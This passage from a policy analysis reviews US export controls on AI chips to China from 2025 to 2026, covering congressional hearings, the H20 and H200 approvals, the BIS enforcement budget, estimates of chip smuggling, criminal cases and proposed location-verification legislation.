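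The two readings are compatible because the first is about how many chips Huawei could make in one year, and the second is about how fast that number and the quality of the chips were improving. A single year's production estimate doesn't show a trend or how powerful each chip is. It is also unclear whether Kessler's "production capacity" included chips that Huawei could assemble from the processors TSMC had already made.

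Later estimates mostly use computing power instead. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, told the House in January 2026 that China could make about 1 to 3 per cent of the computing power that the United States and its partners could, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses warn Congress against AI chip sales to China*. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* in June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a policy institute, that Huawei's output for 2026 would be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 1 to 2 per cent of American output.

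A rough conversion makes that comparable with Kessler's number. According to published specifications, a B300 performs about three times as many 16-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 910C, so 200,000 of the Huawei chips would equal about 65,000 B300s. The 2026 range would therefore mean between no growth in computing power over the year and an increase to about two and a half times as much. Even the high end would leave Huawei far behind, because American output was also growing.

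### From the H20 to the H200

Gregory Meeks, still the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, worried at the June hearing that the administration was mixing export controls with trade talks. American and Chinese negotiators had reached a tentative truce in London that week. "Export controls have been strong and I'm confident that they will remain strong," Kessler told him. He added that he planned no immediate new restrictions on chip sales to China.

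Events over the next two months supported what Meeks had said. The Congressional Research Service reported that in July BIS dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. In August BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which had needed a licence since April, and of AMD's similar MI308. The US government would receive 15 per cent of the proceeds.

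The payment raised legal and political problems. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and the law that gives BIS its powers bars it from charging for licences. Former officials objected that the United States had always refused to bargain over national security controls when China asked it to. The Congressional Research Service noted that China raised security concerns about the H20 once it was approved, possibly to press for better chips.

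President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters that met conditions on security, testing and production. This was a much bigger step than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory.

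Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on AI competition with China on 14 January 2026. He said the H200 sales to China were a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" its military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). In his written statement, Pottinger (2026) disputed the argument that China was catching up so fast that America might as well sell it chips. He wrote that China's "central bottleneck" in AI was its lack of advanced chips and its inability to make them at scale.

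Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, defended the decision the same day at another House hearing (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Supporters of such sales generally say the sales keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers and earn money for American research. BIS later stressed the extra security requirements in the January rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

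The disagreement depends largely on what a Chinese company would do without the H200. If it would buy a Huawei chip instead, an American sale takes business from Huawei and adds less to China's computing power, but if Huawei has no chip to sell, the H200 is almost all gain for China. The estimates of Huawei's output, including one from the administration's own head of BIS, support Pottinger on this point, at least in the short run.

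Kessler returned to the committee on 14 July 2026. His prepared statement did not mention the H200, but when questioned he said there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him as saying that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

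The approvals were much larger. Data the committee released in November show that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips and Alibaba's 75,000. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

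Kessler's answer in July was consistent with these figures, because approvals are not sales, but it gave little idea of what BIS had already permitted. If the companies used the approvals in full, China would receive more than four times as many chips as Kessler had thought Huawei could make in 2025, and each would be faster than Huawei's. Also in November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

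### Money and agents for enforcement

Both of Kessler's House hearings were formally about the BIS budget. The administration asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, compared with $191 million in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) allocates $106 million of the increase to enforcement, where each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. Axios reported that Kessler said the money would pay for nearly 200 more agents in the United States, and that another $6 million would go to engineers and technical experts.

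Huizenga called the enforcement increase "a bold and necessary step" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement* (2025). Kamlager-Dove also supported it, but she said "We can't just slow China down" and objected to the president's proposed 54 per cent cut to the National Science Foundation's spending on chip research.

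Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for fiscal 2026, about two-fifths of the $112 million increase it had requested. Kessler came back in July 2026 to ask for much more:

| | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $191 million to $303 million | $235 million to $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million to $192 million | $122 million to $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 to 473 | 299 to 669 |
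| Enforcement officers overseas | 12 to 30 | 25 to 65 |

Lutnick had told House appropriators in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's figures in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) seem to support this, with penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He called penalties before Trump took office "anemic." But 2024 was a convenient starting year, since BIS had fined Seagate $300 million in 2023. Totals like these depend on one or two settlements with large companies, and a smuggler's front company is much less likely to pay.

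Members of both parties also asked why BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for eight months, according to Legis1 (2026). More agents would not have ended that pause, which critics blamed on trade diplomacy with Beijing. Meeks again objected to using export controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks.

Three of the four enforcement cases in Kessler's statement were settlements over chipmaking equipment, design software, and electronics and car software. Only the fourth involved advanced chips themselves. In that case, prosecutors had charged three people with diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers through Southeast Asia.

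## Outside analysts in 2025: smuggled chips and gaps in the rules

Eleven months before prosecutors brought the server case, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was asking Nvidia about chips that might be reaching China through Southeast Asia. On 16 April 2025 its leaders, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, released an investigation of DeepSeek. The company had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and might have got around US export controls to obtain them, according to the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

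### Where DeepSeek's chips came from

The number came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. SemiAnalysis counted about 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s.

A Chinese company could have bought most of these chips legally. Nvidia could sell China the H800 until the October 2023 update and the H20 until April 2025, and A100s were available before the first chip rule. The H100s, a sixth of the total, are harder to explain because they were still new when BIS restricted them, but DeepSeek could have rented them in a foreign data centre without breaking any US rule. The count was therefore a reason to investigate but weak evidence of smuggling.

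Nine days later, the House Select Committee on China dropped its caution and wrote in *The Select* (2025) that the chips "were illicitly diverted" with the help of shell companies, but it added no evidence for this stronger claim.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also asked Nvidia to identify customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that the products in its Singapore sales went to places such as Taiwan and the United States, "not to China". That answer covers only where the products first went, not what the buyers did with them afterwards.

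The House Select Committee on China (2026) discussed Nvidia's technical support for DeepSeek in a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The committee conceded, in Nvidia's favor, that nothing in the public record had identified DeepSeek as a military contractor at the time.

### Toner, Jensen and Allen on whether the controls had failed

Witnesses before other committees drew different lessons from DeepSeek. Helen Toner of CSET told a House Judiciary subcommittee on 7 May 2025 that DeepSeek had imported its chips legally, and she thought its success was little evidence against the current rules. According to Export Compliance Daily, she pointed out that DeepSeek could no longer buy such chips and that its chief executive called access to them his biggest limitation.

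Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute, told the same hearing that the controls had "utterly been futile". He said Chinese companies kept advancing by using loopholes, third countries and subsidies, while American companies lost sales. The subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, was closer to Toner's view and said the controls had helped the United States keep its advantage.

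Toner and Jensen were partly using different standards. Jensen's evidence shows that the controls did not stop China's progress, but it cannot show how far China would have got with unlimited chips. Toner's evidence from DeepSeek's chief executive is more relevant to that question, because he was a buyer describing his own shortage.

Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, blamed the government's slowness. He told a House Science subcommittee on 8 April that officials argue over whether to make a surprise attack or none, then settle on "attack without the surprise", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*. He said BIS took a year to restrict the H800, and Chinese companies bought large numbers in the meantime. He added that the administration signalled its controls on high-bandwidth memory in July 2024 but did not impose them until December,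 which let Huawei collect a "multi-year stockpile".

Allen criticized how the government carried out the export controls, not the controls themselves. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee in December that the controls had contributed significantly to the American lead. Without them, he thought, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been in China. He cited DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results.

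Allen also responded to the common objection that controls only push China to build its own industry. He agreed that they increase China's desire to do so. But the memory maker YMTC had put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it. Wanting domestic suppliers also doesn't guarantee that China will have them. China came to dominate solar cells without any US controls on the equipment, and Allen attributed that dominance largely to the technology being simpler.

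### The June hearing and two bills

The Select Committee heard from three outside witnesses on 25 June 2025. Mark Beall, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said the controls had "a number of very glaring gaps" and cited reports of large-scale smuggling, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls*. He asked Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which deals with the physical movement of chips, and the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with using them remotely.

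Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wanted more technical staff at the Commerce Department. He was answering Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, who had heard that China could buy chips with less computing power but more memory bandwidth than the best ones. The H20 fits that description. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so gains from strict controls, though Allen and several former officials had also asked for more resources for BIS. Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence policy institute, supported the controls but expected China to improve anyway and wanted other measures as well.

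Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. It would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. By April 2026 the House Select Committee on China was describing a more flexible bill that would let Commerce choose any technical measures that reliably detect diversion.

A chip can show roughly where it is without a GPS receiver. In one proposed method, a server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server (200 × 10 ÷ 2). A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer.

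The method cannot locate a chip that is offline, though a missing reply would at least give investigators a place to start. Anyone who extracts a chip's key could reply from somewhere else. The method can easily distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but it is too coarse to show which side of a border a chip is on.

In August 2025, Nvidia argued that backdoors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Those features go further than location checks, but foreign customers might also distrust location checks. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia that summer about possible tracking features in the H20.

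Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the policy institute Silverado Policy Accelerator, answered these objections at a Select Committee hearing in April 2026. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), he described the bill as an investigative tool that would not stop a chip from working, wherever it was. He had proposed a method that needs neither GPS nor communications hardware inside the chip.

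Nvidia later built its own system, "Fleet Intelligence". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that the company had deployed it to help detect smuggling, but that not every customer or country would accept it. The deployment greatly weakens the argument that location checks are impractical. The commercial problem remains, and a voluntary system is least effective against buyers who plan to divert chips, because they can refuse it.

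Location verification would also not prevent remote renting, because the rented chips are where the exporter said they would be. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2025, would let BIS restrict remote access as it restricts exports, but BIS would still have to write the rules.

The committee's 2026 report gives the example of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which was reportedly using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. At published speeds, those chips have about half the processing power of the 200,000 chips that Jeffrey Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. Beall had also warned about overseas data centres, and thought the risk depended on whether the United States or the host country controlled them.

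Neither bill was law in April 2026, when the committee urged Congress to pass both.

### McGuire and Ball on chipmaking equipment

On 20 November 2025, Huizenga's House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute, called controls on this equipment the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China. McGuire (2025) argued in *Protecting the Foundation* that China cannot make advanced chips without American and allied machines, and that these machines are unusually hard to copy.

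McGuire thought the existing controls had slowed China but left large gaps. The Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched the US controls, so advanced Chinese plants could still get some tools, parts and repairs from those allies. He wanted China-wide restrictions on any equipment capable of advanced production. He also wanted to suspend allies' exemptions from US foreign direct product rules until those countries adopt matching controls. The exemptions cover 33 countries, according to Medill on the Hill.

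Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, saw the same gap between American and allied rules. His main example was immersion lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML was still selling to Chinese customers. These machines use an older technique than the extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy. Ball called the result the "worst of both worlds" because American companies lost revenue and China still gained ground.

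The two differed most in how they judged the policy so far. McGuire said that US controls were working, though not well enough, and that Washington could close the gap by extending its rules to allied companies. Ball emphasized more what controls cost American companies when foreign competitors can keep selling.

Trade figures support both of them. China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, the family that includes immersion tools, rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, according to the Select Committee's 2026 report. Alperovitch said the American share of China's equipment imports fell from 23 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent in 2025. With a share that small, the United States can do little by restricting only its own exports.

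But forcing allies to comply also has drawbacks. Allen had warned in April that using the foreign direct product rule on their machines would be "incredibly imposing upon our allies" and might lead them to replace American parts. McGuire thought companies would find it nearly impossible to design around the rule, since American technology is used throughout the supply chain. McGuire is probably right for the next few years, because replacing precision components is slow, but Allen's worry is harder to dismiss over a longer period.

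Like Gregory Meeks, Sydney Kamlager-Dove objected to bargaining with export controls. She added that other countries might now see any new restriction as a return to the trade war. Kevin Wolf, who testified again, wanted BIS to hire more technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

Every total for smuggled chips is an estimate because smugglers do not report their sales. The best-known estimates in 2025 came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a policy institute. CNAS (2023) had expected only small numbers at first, with larger operations to follow. In a June 2025 CNAS paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist combined public evidence with a probability model to estimate the 2024 total. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their estimate. The research group Epoch AI lists its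 later estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Probably hundreds of chips, possibly low thousands |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | All years to the end of 2025 | Equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, median 660,000 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2024–2025 | Trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia |

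The rows are not directly comparable because CNAS counted chips in a single year, while Epoch AI measured computing power over several years, and one of Nvidia's newer chips counts as more than one H100. The ranges are also very wide. Epoch AI's median would be about a third of all the computing power in China, which would make smuggling one of the country's main sources of AI chips.

The Malaysian figure is a useful check because it comes from customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, values 140,000 smuggled chips at $5 billion to $7 billion. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 65,000 to 90,000 chips. Differences in how the two countries classify goods or record shipments in transit could explain part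 of the gap.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls. On 7 August, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cited that report in a letter to the chairmen of Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee. He asked them to hold a hearing on whether Nvidia knew about the diversion and what it was doing to prevent it.

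Huang had said in May that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Carson found this hard to believe, because Nvidia had described its data-centre hardware as difficult to hide or move, and sellers were openly advertising restricted chips on Chinese social media. The advertisements were good evidence of smuggling, but they did not show what Nvidia knew about any particular customer.

### Prosecutions and the hearings of 2026

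By April 2026 the Select Committee could list a series of criminal cases:

| Date | Place | Charges or arrests | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore | Nine arrests, three people charged | Servers with Nvidia chips |
| August 2025 | California | Two people charged | Tens of millions of dollars of chips |
| November 2025 | Florida | Four people charged | 400 A100s |
| December 2025 | Texas and elsewhere | One guilty plea, two more people charged | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s |
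| March 2026 | New York | Three people charged, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers |
| March 2026 | United States | Three people charged | Attempted order of 750 servers, worth $170 million |

Apart from the guilty plea, these were allegations. Most involve intermediaries in Southeast Asia and false information about the final buyer. They support what Beall told the committee, and are a marked change from 2023, when Matthew Axelrod's list of enforcement actions included no AI chips. But one case accounts for most of the money, so the totals are a poor measure of how often smugglers get caught.

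That case also raises doubts about inspections. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, Moolenaar (2026) said at the hearing on 16 April that the accused had used fake servers to convince US officers that the chips were still in Southeast Asia. If prosecutors prove this, it will show that an end-use check can fail even when inspectors reach the right building. Moolenaar also said that between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand chips had been smuggled, but he didn't name a source.

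David Peters, who held Axelrod's former post at BIS, had testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 25 February. He described recent penalties and asked for more money and staff, according to Govly's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). Members doubted that the penalties were high enough. Alperovitch later suggested using civil penalties more often, since they require less proof than a criminal conviction and can include the loss of export privileges.

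New evidence about DeepSeek emerged in December 2025, when unnamed sources told The Information that smugglers had brought the company Nvidia's Blackwell chips from data centres abroad (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). A US official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, but did not explain how it had obtained them (ARY News, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). BIS had never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so these accounts are much stronger evidence of a breach than the 60,000 chips in the April 2025 report. But they concern later chips and a later model, and don't settle where the earlier H100s came from.

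Huang answered questions in public on 3 December 2026. He had declined to testify before Senate Banking in June, and Warren had criticised him for it in *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026). In December he told the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

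He said the problem lay further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers with links to China's military. Huang replied that these were not his customers and that knowing the end users was "a real problem".

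In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of having "repeatedly lied" about his chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. After the hearing, the company said his testimony had made clear its compliance with export control laws. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

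Nvidia could have obeyed the law even while smugglers moved its chips, since a supplier may not know what its customers' customers do. But Huang's assurance covers only what Nvidia believed, which depends on how thoroughly it investigated. Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia technology, and about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang does not believe she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the committee that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent press reports.
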